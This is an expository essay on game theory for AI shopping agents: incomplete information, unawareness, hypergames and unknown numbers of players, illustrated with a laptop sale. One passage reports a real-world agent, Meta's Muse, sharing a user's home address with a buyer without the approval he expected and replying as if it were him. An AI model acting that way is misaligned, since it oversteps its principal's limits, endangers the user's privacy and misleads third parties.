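# Strategic AI agents when the players and outcomes are not commonly known

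## What game theory assumes and what AI agents face

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price wars, and political scientists use it to analyse arms control. Most of its standard results rest on the strong assumption that everyone knows who is playing, what each player can do and how much each player values each outcome, or at least that everyone works from the same list of possibilities.

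That assumption may not hold for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. By late 2026, ordinary people had agents that could haggle, buy and sell for them on the open internet. Such an agent may not know who is on the other side of a trade, or what its own user would consider a good result. It may also not realize that it lacks this knowledge. It can then reason competently about the wrong game and do harm without any harmful aim. An agent can also do harm because it understands its situation but pursues a bad goal, or because it holds permissions that nobody should have given it. A remedy for one of these faults may do little for the others.

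### A sale as a game

Suppose a buyer authorises an AI agent to pay up to $500 for a used laptop, and the seller's agent will accept $350 or more. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, so a deal creates $150 for them to divide. At $400, the buyer's side gets $100 and the seller's side gets $50.

To treat this as a game, a theorist has to specify the players, their actions, their payoffs and their information. The players are those whose choices affect the outcome and who choose with an aim, here the two agents. Their actions are the moves open to them, such as making an offer, accepting one or walking away. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. At a price of *p* dollars, the payoff is 500 − *p* for the buyer's side and *p* − 350 for the seller's, and it is zero for both if the talks fail. Information is what each player knows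 when it moves. The buyer's agent knows the $500 limit and probably does not know the $350 one.

The usual way to predict play is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (full plans of action) in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose each agent submits one sealed figure, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If both write $420, neither has a reason to change, because a lower bid or a higher ask would prevent the sale, and a higher bid or a lower ask would only get that agent a worse price. The same is true if both write any other price from $350 to $500. There are also equilibria with no sale. If the buyer's agent writes $300 and the seller's agent writes $550, neither can make the sale happen by changing its own figure without taking a loss.

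A game can have more than one equilibrium, so the agents still need some reason to expect one over another. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. They can meet on any floor as long as both go there, so each has to guess where the other expects them to look.

### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Guesses of this kind end when the players have common knowledge, which is more than everybody knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. This is mutual knowledge. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too,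 and so on without end. The fact has become common knowledge, and the students can act on it together, for instance by going for coffee.

A long but finite chain of such knowledge is a poor substitute for common knowledge, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with a simple game. Two players would gain by both taking a risky action, but only in certain circumstances, which only the first player observes. Her computer emails the news to the second player, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If the first player plays safe in ordinary circumstances, the only equilibrium is for both always to play safe, however many confirmations have arrived, because doubt about the last message carries back through the whole chain. Two AI agents that exchange automatic receipts also do not get common knowledge from them.

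In the textbook case, the players, their actions, their payoffs and usually everyone's rationality are common knowledge. If both limits in the laptop sale were common knowledge, the agents would only have to agree on how to split $150. Real bargainers keep their limits private, and for a long time game theory was of little help to them.

### Harsanyi's types

The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to the infinite regress that ignorance about payoffs seems to start. What the buyer's agent should offer depends on what it expects the seller's minimum to be, on what it thinks the seller's agent expects the buyer's maximum to be, on what it thinks the seller's agent thinks the buyer's agent expects, and so on. With *n* players, each has to form *n* − 1 expectations about the others' payoffs and (*n* − 1)²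 expectations about their expectations. For ten players, that means 9 and then 81, and the higher levels add more.

Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a "type" for each player, which contains all of that player's private information: its payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the probability distribution behind the draw. In Harsanyi's example of two firms that compete on price, two draws fix the costs and finances of each firm, and two more fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint distribution of all four draws, and each sees the outcome of the two that concern it. They are like card players who know the deck but can't see each other's hands, a situation that game theory could already handle. Theorists call the result a Bayesian game. Its Nash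 equilibria, in which every type does as well as it can on average given the distribution, are called Bayesian equilibria.

To apply the method to the laptop sale, suppose the seller's agent is either a flexible type that accepts $350 or a firm type that wants at least $450, and let *q* be the probability that it is flexible. The buyer's agent can make one final offer. An offer of $350 gains $150 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 150*q* dollars on average. An offer of $450 gains $50 for certain, so the low offer is better whenever *q* is above one third. At *q* = 0.6, for instance, the low offer is worth $90 on average, compared with $50 for the high one. The buyer's agent can therefore act sensibly without knowing the seller's limit, as long as it has a list of possible limits and a probability for each.

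In the technical sense, incomplete information means that a player is unsure of some feature of the game but has listed the possibilities and weighted them. Harsanyi recognises that players may not know what their actions will physically bring about, how much anyone values the results, or which strategies are available to whom, and he reduces all of this to ignorance about payoffs. To do this for strategies, he defines each player's set of strategies as everything that *anyone* in the game thinks that player might conceivably be able to do. He then treats a strategy that is not in fact available as one with a payoff so bad that the player would never use it. Harsanyi argues that no generality is lost by assuming that everyone knows this combined set.

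This seems right for a player who doubts whether a rival can do something, but not for one to whom the possibility has never occurred. If the seller's agent can think of a trick that the buyer's agent cannot, the trick goes into the combined set, and the theory treats the buyer's agent as if it had known about the trick all along. The theory also fixes the list of players from the start. Game theorists call the failure to conceive of a possibility "unawareness", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard models of knowledge cannot represent it.

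The shared distribution is a further demand, and a disputed one. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi separates "consistent" games, in which all the players' beliefs derive from a single underlying distribution, from "inconsistent" ones, in which no such distribution exists. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the usual picture, in which players behave as though someone had drawn them at random from populations whose make-up everybody knows, and adds that the fit between these solutions and ordinary subjective probability has been controversial. For regular traders in an old market the picture is at least a fair idealisation, since they have all watched the same prices for years. It is harder to say why agents from two different companies, which met a minute ago, should start from the same distribution. (Two copies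 of one model might come closer to it than two human strangers do, which is a slightly odd result.)

### Agents in an open market

A consumer agent uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the agent's model runs in a loop, so it can take further steps while the user is looking elsewhere. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the laptop sale, the payoffs belong to the two principals, and each agent has to work them out from whatever its principal has told it.

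Meta launched an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can send email, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. Within weeks, Muse had arranged to sell a computer keyboard that Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology, had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Robb had switched Muse on as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that a buyer asked whether the keyboard was still available and Muse immediately said yes. Muse agreed on a price with the buyer and gave him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was not there and knew nothing of the sale. The buyer, who believed throughout that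 he was writing to Robb, waited 20 minutes and left.

The human buyer clearly had the wrong picture of who was playing, while Muse's problem looks more like a gap in its instructions than a misreading of the game. Robb had entered the address as the pickup location and says he never agreed to its release. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting allowed Muse to answer messages, but Robb expected another request for approval before any visit. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse checks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but can do "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. Someone or something has to decide what counts as low-risk,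 and a principal and an agent may disagree about whether giving a stranger a home address qualifies.

Agents in such a market normally negotiate and trade with strangers, some of whom have reason to hide what they are. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that online services are preparing for large numbers of agents seeking the same tickets or goods, and that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Such a rule may keep some agents out, but it also rewards those that pass for human.

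Many of these agents will be copies of one another. The Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny, reported 3 million downloads of Muse by late September. A Muse agent trying to buy a laptop may well negotiate with another Muse agent, or compete with a dozen more for the same laptop, and it is not obvious whether it should treat copies of itself as independent rivals.

Others may also have interests in the sale that neither principal has in mind. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If the cut were 5 percent, the company would earn $25 on a laptop sold at $500, $18 on one sold at $360 and nothing if the talks failed. The buyer would be equally well off paying $500 or making no deal. Such a fee may or may not influence how an agent bargains,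 but it gives the company a stake in the result, which a model with only two interested parties leaves out.

These tasks also do not always have a natural end. OpenAI made its agents, called dots, available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they can take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for apartments that fit a budget. An agent sent to buy one laptop is playing a game with a last move, but it is much less clear what the last move is for an agent that looks after someone's shopping indefinitely.

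### Four ways to misread the laptop sale

An agent with perfectly good arithmetic can still go wrong over the laptop in at least four ways.

1. There is a player it has not thought of. The seller's agent is also talking to a second buyer, who has offered $430. The first buyer's agent holds out at $360, as it would against a lone seller, and loses the laptop.
2. It misidentifies a player. The account that offers the laptop belongs to a thief and not to the owner, or a message that raises the limit to $700 seems to come from the principal and in fact comes from the seller.
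3. A payoff matters that nobody specified. The principal named a top price and did not mention the battery, the warranty or the privacy of a home address. The agent closes at $380, which looks like a $120 gain, and the laptop will not hold a charge.
4. It misjudges the end. It takes the seller's "final offer" for the last round when there would have been three more, or it squeezes a dealer from whom its principal meant to buy again every year.

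Most of these errors have a milder form, in which the agent gives the truth too low a probability, and a more stubborn form, in which the agent has never considered it. An agent that gives a 5 percent chance to the seller being a thief is playing a Bayesian game with two types of seller. The 5 percent may be far too low, but a missing receipt or an odd payment request can raise it. An agent that has never considered theft has no probability to raise, and may conclude from the same missing receipt only that the seller is untidy.

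## Games in which players see different games

A buyer's agent that has never thought of theft may at first behave exactly like one that has considered theft and dismissed it. Both pay for the laptop without asking for a receipt. If the seller is a thief, the second agent is mistaken rather than unaware, because it knows theft can happen but is wrongly sure that this seller is honest. More evidence may correct an uncertain player, and a good argument may correct a mistaken one, but someone first has to tell an unaware player that the possibility exists.

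*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned his house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted one. Hart did not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knew that he did not know about them. The paper also distinguishes failing to foresee something from failing to understand it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in the paper's sense because she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

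An agent built on a language model can presumably describe every common marketplace scam if asked, so it has the concept of a thief, but it may still plan a purchase without taking any scam into account. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) allows for both cases. A player's picture of the game may be too small because the player is unaware of something, or because it modelled only the aspects that seemed crucial. Such omissions are probably a bigger problem for language models than missing concepts. A single question can repair an omission if someone knows which one to ask.

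### What a list of possible states cannot express

The standard model of knowledge starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the seller is a thief. In every state the player considers certain states possible, and it knows an event if the event holds in all of them. *K(E)* denotes the states in which the player knows the event *E*, *U(E)* denotes those in which it is unaware of *E*, and ¬ means "not". One possible definition of unawareness uses only knowledge, so that a player is unaware of *E* if it does not know *E*, does not know that it does not know *E*, and so on.

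Dekel and colleagues test this with a story about Sherlock Holmes. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, the cat howls. Watson draws the right conclusion from either noise. When the night is quiet, Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing and still considers all three states possible. Watson then does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he does not know this, because in one of the states he considers possible, the dog barks and he does know it. The same holds at every further level, so he seems to be unaware of the human intruder.

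The definition also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder. He is unaware of the intruder only on quiet nights, so the event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is the same set of states as the event "the night is quiet". By the definition, Watson is never unaware of that event, because in every state he knows that he does not know it. This is a problem because a person can reasonably suspect that she has overlooked something, but she cannot have in mind exactly what it is.

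So Dekel and colleagues stop trying to define unawareness and only list three conditions that it should meet.

1. A player that is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*. They call this plausibility.
2. A player never knows that it is unaware of *E*, so *KU(E)* is empty. This is KU introspection.
3. A player that is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*. This is AU introspection.

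The standard model adds a condition with the name of necessitation: a player always knows whatever holds in every state, for instance that the seller either is or is not a thief. Together the four conditions rule out unawareness altogether, and the proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that the player is unaware of *E*. By AU introspection, it is unaware of its own unawareness. Plausibility, applied to that unawareness, then implies that it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. But by KU introspection it never knows that it is unaware, so "the player does not know that it is unaware of *E*" holds in every state. The player thus fails to know something that holds in every state, which necessitation forbids. In symbols, with Ω for the set of all states,

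*U(E)* ⊆ *UU(E)* ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU(E)* = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅.

A model that gives up necessitation still restricts unawareness severely. If it keeps only monotonicity, a player that knows *E* also knows everything that *E* implies. Any knowledge then implies knowledge of Ω, so a player that is unaware of one thing knows nothing. An even stranger result follows if the model also gives up monotonicity and requires only that a player that is aware of a claim know the trivial truths about it. A player that is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything, so an agent that has overlooked the thief must also have overlooked the laptop.

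Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of the same states as both the analyst's and the player's descriptions of how the world might be. In such models, every claim is either true or false in each state, and whether the player knows a claim depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest adding "subjective" states, in which some claims are neither true nor false. Their small example has one real state and one subjective state, which the player takes to be the true one. The player is unaware of exactly the claims with no truth value in the subjective state, and all three conditions hold.

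In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a general model of unawareness for several players that meets all the conditions theorists had proposed by then. Such models replace the single set of states with many, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. If a buyer's agent is unaware of theft, it reasons within a set of states whose vocabulary has no word for theft, while the analyst can use a richer set.

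Not everyone accepts that the standard model has failed. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard states may be inadequate for one of them but can serve for the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that any player with real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use that condition to refute the model, and proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. The objection seems fair against the first result but has less force against the other two results, which do not require full necessitation.

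### Unawareness and probability zero

An economist may object that none of this changes how players act. On this view, a player that has never thought of a thief acts like one that gives a thief probability zero, and Harsanyi's theory allows probabilities of zero.

This is largely right for games with a single simultaneous choice, as Feinberg proves. He translates any such game with unawareness into an ordinary game with incomplete information, in which each player is certain that it is playing the smaller game it sees. An action that no one in that smaller game thinks of gets a payoff of minus infinity, much as Harsanyi treated unavailable strategies. The translation leaves every player's best choices unchanged.

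The translation preserves the players' choices but not the reasons for them. It puts all the states into one standard set, to which the result of Dekel and colleagues applies, so no player in the translated game is unaware of anything. A player who was unaware of a possibility is instead modeled as certain that it is false. This difference matters once players communicate. Suppose a stranger offers the buyer's agent one cent in return for a promise to pay a million dollars if the seller turns out to be a thief. An agent that has considered theft and given it probability zero should accept, since it expects to keep the cent and never have to pay. An agent that is unaware of theft will probably not accept, because it learns from the offer that sellers can be thieves. It now needs a probability for theft, which Bayes' rule can't supply because the rule only revises existing probabilities.

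Feinberg also replies, more technically, that the natural version of Nash equilibrium for games with unawareness does not correspond to any known solution of the translated game. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts equilibrium in such games.

### Hypergames

In 1977 the conflict researcher Peter Bennett proposed a more direct approach, which was to write down a separate game for each participant instead of looking for one game that everybody is playing. He called the collection a hypergame. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines it as a set of players *N* together with a perceived game *G*ᵢ for each player *i*. Each perceived game has its own list of players, with a list of actions and a ranking of the outcomes for each of them. A player's list may leave out someone who is in fact playing. The rankings replace numerical payoffs because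 it is often easier to say which of two real outcomes somebody prefers than to put a number on each.

In the survey's running example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but one, here called Ann, knows all three moves and the other, Ben, knows only Rock and Paper. If Ann also had only Rock and Paper, Paper would be Ben's better move whatever she did, because it beats Rock and ties with Paper. How the two play depends on how much each knows about the other's game. Hypergame theorists describe this knowledge in levels.

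- At level 0 there is no misperception. Both know all three moves and choose each with probability one third.
- At level 1 each takes its own game for everyone's. Ben plays Paper. Ann assumes that Ben knows all three moves and still mixes evenly, so she wins, ties and loses equally often.
- At level 2 at least one player realises that the other may see a different game. If Ann finds out that Ben does not know Scissors, she plays Scissors and wins every time.
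- At level 3 a player also has a view of what others believe about third parties' games or its own. Suppose that Ben has learned about Scissors and knows that Ann thinks he has not. He plays Rock, and Ann loses.

Ben's first encounter with Scissors is an example of what Bennett called strategic surprise, an unexpected outcome caused by a difference between the perceived games. The survey compares it to Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis of the fall of France. Theorists usually stop at level 3, partly because experiments suggest that people rarely reason further.

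Hypergames also have their own equilibrium concept, the hypergame Nash equilibrium, which requires a single set of strategies to be a Nash equilibrium in every perceived game. Ann and Ben's hypergame has none, because the only equilibrium in Ben's game is for both to play Paper, and in Ann's game she would switch to Scissors. The concept works for misperceptions that don't affect the result, but gives no answer for many that do.

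Another branch of the theory gives up the search for equilibrium and helps one player to choose. It grew out of military planning, and its tool is the hypergame normal form, a table in which the player lists several ways the opponent may be reasoning and gives each a weight. In the survey's example, Ann gives weight 0.5 to an opponent who cannot play Scissors and chooses evenly between Rock and Paper, 0.25 to one who plays the equilibrium mix, and 0.25 to one who plays the frequencies that researchers found in online games. Averaged over the three, she expects Rock 41 percent of the time, Paper 42 percent and Scissors 17 percent. Paper then earns her about 0.25 points a round. But she may be wrong about all three, so the method also includes a number *g* between 0 and 1 for the fear of being outguessed:

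value of a plan = (1 − *g*) × its average result against the expected opponent + *g* × its worst result.

The worst result for Paper is −1, so its value is 0.25(1 − *g*) − *g*, which falls below zero once *g* exceeds about 0.2. Ann then does better with the even mix, which earns zero against anyone. The parameter is crude, and the theory does not determine how large it should be, but it lets Ann account for the chance that the whole list is wrong, which a Bayesian player has no way to represent.

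Nearly half of the works on agents guided by hypergames contain no running system, according to a survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues. For its current version, they searched for the phrase "hypergame theory" in April 2026 and found 380 works. Most only mentioned hypergames in passing, and they kept the 49 in which a hypergame guides what an agent does, rather than helping an analyst understand a conflict afterwards. The agents in the 49 works include simulated hackers, network defenders, drones and cars. Cybersecurity is the largest field, because defenders there deliberately give attackers a false picture, for instance with decoy servers. The survey counts 12 of the 49 works as experimental and 15 as practical. Of the 15 practical ones, 9 use a simplified version of the theory. Only three of the 49 explain in detail how the agent is built.

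The survey describes two studies with language models, one on guessing games and one on detecting coalitions. It lists misalignment between agents, and between agents and people, as an unexplored opportunity. There is still no general language for agents to write down hypergames and reason with them. Hypergame theory can describe the failed sale of Robb's keyboard quite well, but there is little evidence so far that it can help a shopping agent avoid such a failure.

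### Views, and views of views

Hypergames were developed one level at a time, but Feinberg defines the whole hierarchy at once. He calls a finite sequence of players a view, and assigns an ordinary game to each view. In the laptop sale, the empty sequence stands for the game as a fully informed outside observer would describe it. The sequence "buyer" stands for the game that the buyer's agent sees, "buyer, seller" for the game that the buyer's agent thinks the seller's agent sees, and so on without limit. Feinberg calls the entire collection of these games a game with unawareness.

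The collection of games must satisfy four conditions. First, the buyer's agent has a view of how the seller's agent sees the game if and only if it counts the seller's agent as a player. Second, the buyer's agent is aware of everything it thinks the seller's agent is aware of. Third, the buyer's agent assumes that the seller's agent knows its own view. Fourth, if a game leaves out a player, its payoffs must match those of the fuller game for some action of the missing player. The second condition matters most, because it lets an agent think that others see less than it does, but never that they see something it cannot conceive of. Under these conditions, each player also sees a game with unawareness of the same kind, so the players can in principle reason as the theorist does.

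A solution then has to give a strategy for every player at every view. Feinberg calls a solution extended rationalizable if each player makes its best response, in the game it sees, to what it expects the others to do in the games it thinks they see. The solution is also an extended Nash equilibrium if any two views that contain the same game and the same account of what the others see, at every level, contain the same strategies. If the numbers of players and actions are finite, such an equilibrium exists even when there are infinitely many different views. If every player is aware of everything, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

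### Alice, Bob and the overlooked row

*Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness* (Frackiewicz, 2018) gives a small example that needs no quantum theory. Alice chooses a row and Bob chooses a column at the same time. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first, then Bob's. The laptop story in the labels is only an illustration. In it, the escrow service holds Bob's money until it has checked the goods.

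| | *b*₁: Bob pays in advance | *b*₂: Bob uses escrow |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁: Alice hands the laptop over in person | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| *a*₂: Alice posts the laptop | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| *a*₃: Alice posts a cheaper machine | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the table is common knowledge, every equilibrium gives each player 2. Let *q* be the probability that Bob pays in advance. Alice gets 2 from *a*₁, 1 + 2*q* from *a*₂ and 1 + 3*q* from *a*₃. She never chooses *a*₂, since *a*₃ is better when *q* is above zero and *a*₁ is better when it is zero. If she might choose *a*₃, Bob prefers escrow, and against escrow she prefers *a*₁. So in equilibrium she hands the laptop over in person, and Bob pays in advance with probability at most one third. Both would do better with an honest sale by post, which gives them 3 each, but Bob has no reason to trust Alice to go through with it.

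Now suppose Bob knows the whole table but thinks Alice has not noticed *a*₃. Alice also knows the whole table, and she knows what Bob thinks. In Feinberg's terms, four views contain the full table: the observer's, Alice's, Bob's, and Alice's view of Bob's view. Bob's view of Alice's view contains only the first two rows, and so does every longer chain, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks she sees.

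Bob therefore starts from the smaller table. One of its equilibria is *a*₂ with *b*₁, which gives each player 3. He expects Alice to post the laptop, so his best response is to pay in advance. Alice foresees this and posts the cheaper machine, so she gets 4 and Bob gets nothing. The strategies form an extended Nash equilibrium, with *a*₃ and *b*₁ in the observer's and Alice's views and *a*₂ and *b*₁ in all the others.

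The result depends on which equilibrium of the smaller table Bob expects, because *a*₁ with *b*₂ is an equilibrium there too. If he expects that one, he can use escrow. Alice then does best to hand the laptop over in person, and both get 2, which is also an extended Nash equilibrium. Frackiewicz selects the other equilibrium of the smaller table because it is more profitable. Another reason to prefer it is that, without the third row, paying in advance is never worse for Bob than escrow and sometimes better. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is part of the definition of equilibrium.

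Both players in this example are aware of every action. Bob's only error is a false belief about what Alice has noticed, and a little doubt about that belief would protect him. Suppose he assigns probability *r* to Alice having noticed *a*₃, and expects her to use it if she has and to post the laptop if she has not. Paying in advance is then worth 3(1 − *r*) to him and escrow is worth 2, so he should switch to escrow once *r* exceeds one third. An agent that believes its counterparty is a simple bot may well set *r* far below that.

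The better informed player does not always gain. In one of Feinberg's examples, the player with a secret move is the one who misjudges the other.

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| *a*₂ | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| *a*₃ | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Here Alice wrongly believes that Bob does not know about *a*₃, and Bob knows that she believes this. She expects him to play *b*₂, aiming for the payoff of 3 each available in the first two rows, so she plans to play *a*₃ for a payoff of 4. Bob anticipates this and plays *b*₃. Both players know every move and reason correctly from their beliefs, but Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, whereas each would get 2 in the only equilibrium under common knowledge.

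Misperception can also help every player. Feinberg considers ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and mutual defection gives both nothing. If all this is common knowledge, the usual argument, which works backwards from the last round, implies that both defect throughout. Suppose instead that each player knows about defection but thinks it has never occurred to the other. Each then cooperates for nine rounds to keep the other unaware, planning to defect alone in the tenth and finish with 21. Both defect in the tenth round, each surprised by the other's defection, and finish with 18 each instead of zero.

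### Awareness along the game tree

Real negotiations unfold over time, and one side can change what the other is aware of. In another of Feinberg's examples, a baker has agreed to deliver to a café on Monday, for a payoff of 1 to her and 2 to the café owner. The owner then notices unexpected roadworks that give the Monday delivery a 50 percent chance of failing. If he says nothing, the baker attempts the delivery and both get zero on average. If he warns her, she can invoke a clause on unforeseen events and deliver on Tuesday at the full price, which gives her 3 and him a loss of 2, so he keeps quiet. A party that knows more may have good reason not to share what it knows, even when it did not cause the other's ignorance.

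*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) develops a separate theory for games of this kind, which it represents as trees of successive moves. An augmented game is such a tree that also records, at each decision point, which courses of play the player moving there is aware of. The theory uses one augmented game to describe the actual situation and another for every game that some player, at some point, believes to be the real one. A rule links each decision point to the game that the player moving there believes is being played.

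In their main example, player A can end the game at once, which pays each player 1, or pass the move to player B. B has an ordinary move that pays A nothing and B 2, and a better one that pays A 2 and B 3. With full awareness, there is an equilibrium in which A passes and B makes the better move. If A has not thought of that move, A ends the game, because passing seems to pay A nothing. Doubt about B's awareness can have the same effect. Suppose A knows about the better move but assigns probability *p* to B being unaware of it. If B uses the move whenever B knows of it, passing is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, so A should pass only if *p* is below one half. Above that, A ends the game and each player gets 1, even if B knew about the better move all along. A could prevent this by telling B about the move, but the game does not allow messages.

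Halpern and Rêgo define a generalised Nash equilibrium in which each player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe it is playing. Each strategy must be a best response within that game. They argue that this is the right requirement because a player cannot plan for a discovery it does not foresee, and cannot change its earlier moves once it has made the discovery.

They also prove that such an equilibrium always exists. The proof treats the B who knows the better move and the B who does not as two different players. It then joins all the augmented games into one large ordinary game, which begins with chance selecting one of them. Each player receives a payoff only in the game it believes is being played. The large game is infinite if there are infinitely many augmented games, but each payoff depends on only finitely many players, which guarantees an ordinary Nash equilibrium.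 The strategies in that equilibrium form a generalised equilibrium of the original game.

This succeeds where the hypergame equilibrium failed for Ann and Ben, because the strategies no longer have to be the same in every perceived game. Ben can play Paper in the belief that Ann will do so too, while Ann, who knows what he is missing, plays Scissors. The method also extends beyond unawareness. The augmented games need not derive from the same underlying game, so players can hold incompatible views about the payoffs, about whose turn it is or about what others have observed, and the existence proof still goes through. (In a further extension, a player can suspect that there are moves it has not thought of.)

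The two theories differ mainly in how they describe a player. Feinberg lists what each player is aware of, what it thinks others are aware of, and so on, while Halpern and Rêgo attach a perceived game to each point of a game tree. Halpern and Rêgo also object to Feinberg's use of a default action for a player whom another player overlooks, because it is unclear what that action should be or why two players who overlook the same third party should assume the same one.

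### Forecasts without a shared game

An equilibrium always exists, but players may not play it. Feinberg explains that equilibrium requires players to respond well to their expectations and those expectations to agree. For agents that have just met, such agreement is as hard to justify as Harsanyi's shared distribution, and harder if they see different games. Agents that had played together often enough to predict each other would probably also have discovered most of what they had overlooked.

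Feinberg's version of the demand requires strategies to agree only where two views contain the same picture. In the laptop table, Bob's actual view is the same as the view Alice correctly attributes to him, so the extended equilibrium requires her forecast of his strategy to be right. Her knowledge of how Bob sees the game does not justify this requirement, because his view leaves him more than one reasonable choice. The equilibrium forecast is therefore little more than a guess, unless the two are copies of one model, which may well choose alike in the same position.

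Rationalizability does not require this agreement. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' strategies, which must themselves be best responses to some beliefs, and so on. In a game with unawareness, each response must make sense in the game that the player sees. When unawareness is translated into probabilities of zero, Feinberg's extended rationalizable strategies are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the translated game, while his extended Nash equilibria are only some of them. Dropping the agreement therefore also means losing Feinberg's technical reply to the probability-zero objection, at least for simultaneous games.

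The drawback is a vaguer forecast. Bob may expect Alice to post the laptop and pay in advance, or he may be sure that she will hand it over in person, in which case escrow is just as good and he may choose that. Alice knows this, so she posts the cheaper machine if she thinks the chance of advance payment is above one third, and otherwise meets him in person. She never posts the right laptop, although Bob is counting on that if he pays in advance. The sale can then end with 4 for Alice and nothing for Bob, with 2 for each, or with 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob if she gambles on advance payment and he uses escrow. No extended equilibrium in which both choose with certainty has that last result, but it is easy to imagine between two agents that have never met.

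However, Bob does not need a forecast, because Escrow gives him a payoff of 2 in every row of the table, whatever Alice has noticed.

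## Players whose number or existence is unknown

Alice and Bob may each misjudge what the other has noticed, but both know that they are the only players. An AI agent in an open market often can't assume it knows who all the players are. When it bids for a laptop, it may know that other agents are probably bidding too, but not how many. It may also have overlooked someone with a stake in the sale, such as the owner of a website it consults. Not knowing the number of players is the easier problem, because the agent can assign a probability to each possible number.

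### Rivals in unknown numbers

Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, developed what has become the usual model for an unknown number of players. The number follows a Poisson distribution, which fits events that occur independently of one another, such as calls arriving at a switchboard. If the average number is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* players is *e*^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!. The players know *λ* but not the actual number. In an earlier version, *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1994), Myerson proves that such games have equilibria and applies them to elections in which voting takes time and effort. A vote is worth casting only if it might decide the result, which depends on how many others vote. Myerson argues that assuming everyone knows exactly who the voters are can make the analysis more complicated and less realistic.

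Two properties distinguish the Poisson distribution. The first is independent actions, which means that the number of players who choose one action gives no information about the number who choose another. The second is environmental equivalence, which means that each player expects as many other players as an outside observer expects in total. This fails if, for example, a sale attracts either one buyer or nine, with equal probability, from a large pool. An outside observer expects five buyers on average. A buyer is nine times as likely to be in the nine-buyer sale as in the one-buyer sale, so it should give the larger sale a probability of 90 percent and expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 others. The buyer's own presence is evidence of a larger sale, which raises its estimate, but it must also exclude itself from the count, which lowers the estimate. In a Poisson game, these two adjustments cancel exactly.

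The Poisson model suits human shoppers who decide separately whether to look for a laptop today. It suits copies of one AI agent less well, since a single software update or price alert can send thousands of them to the same shop at once. If the average is 10,000 agents, the model implies that the actual number will rarely differ from it by more than 2 or 3 percent, which seems far too narrow a range. Milchtaich provides a more general theory of "random-player games", in which chance determines the number of players and their types. It includes Poisson games and ordinary Bayesian games as special cases, and also allows for players who arrive together. However, someone still has to supply the probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theory.

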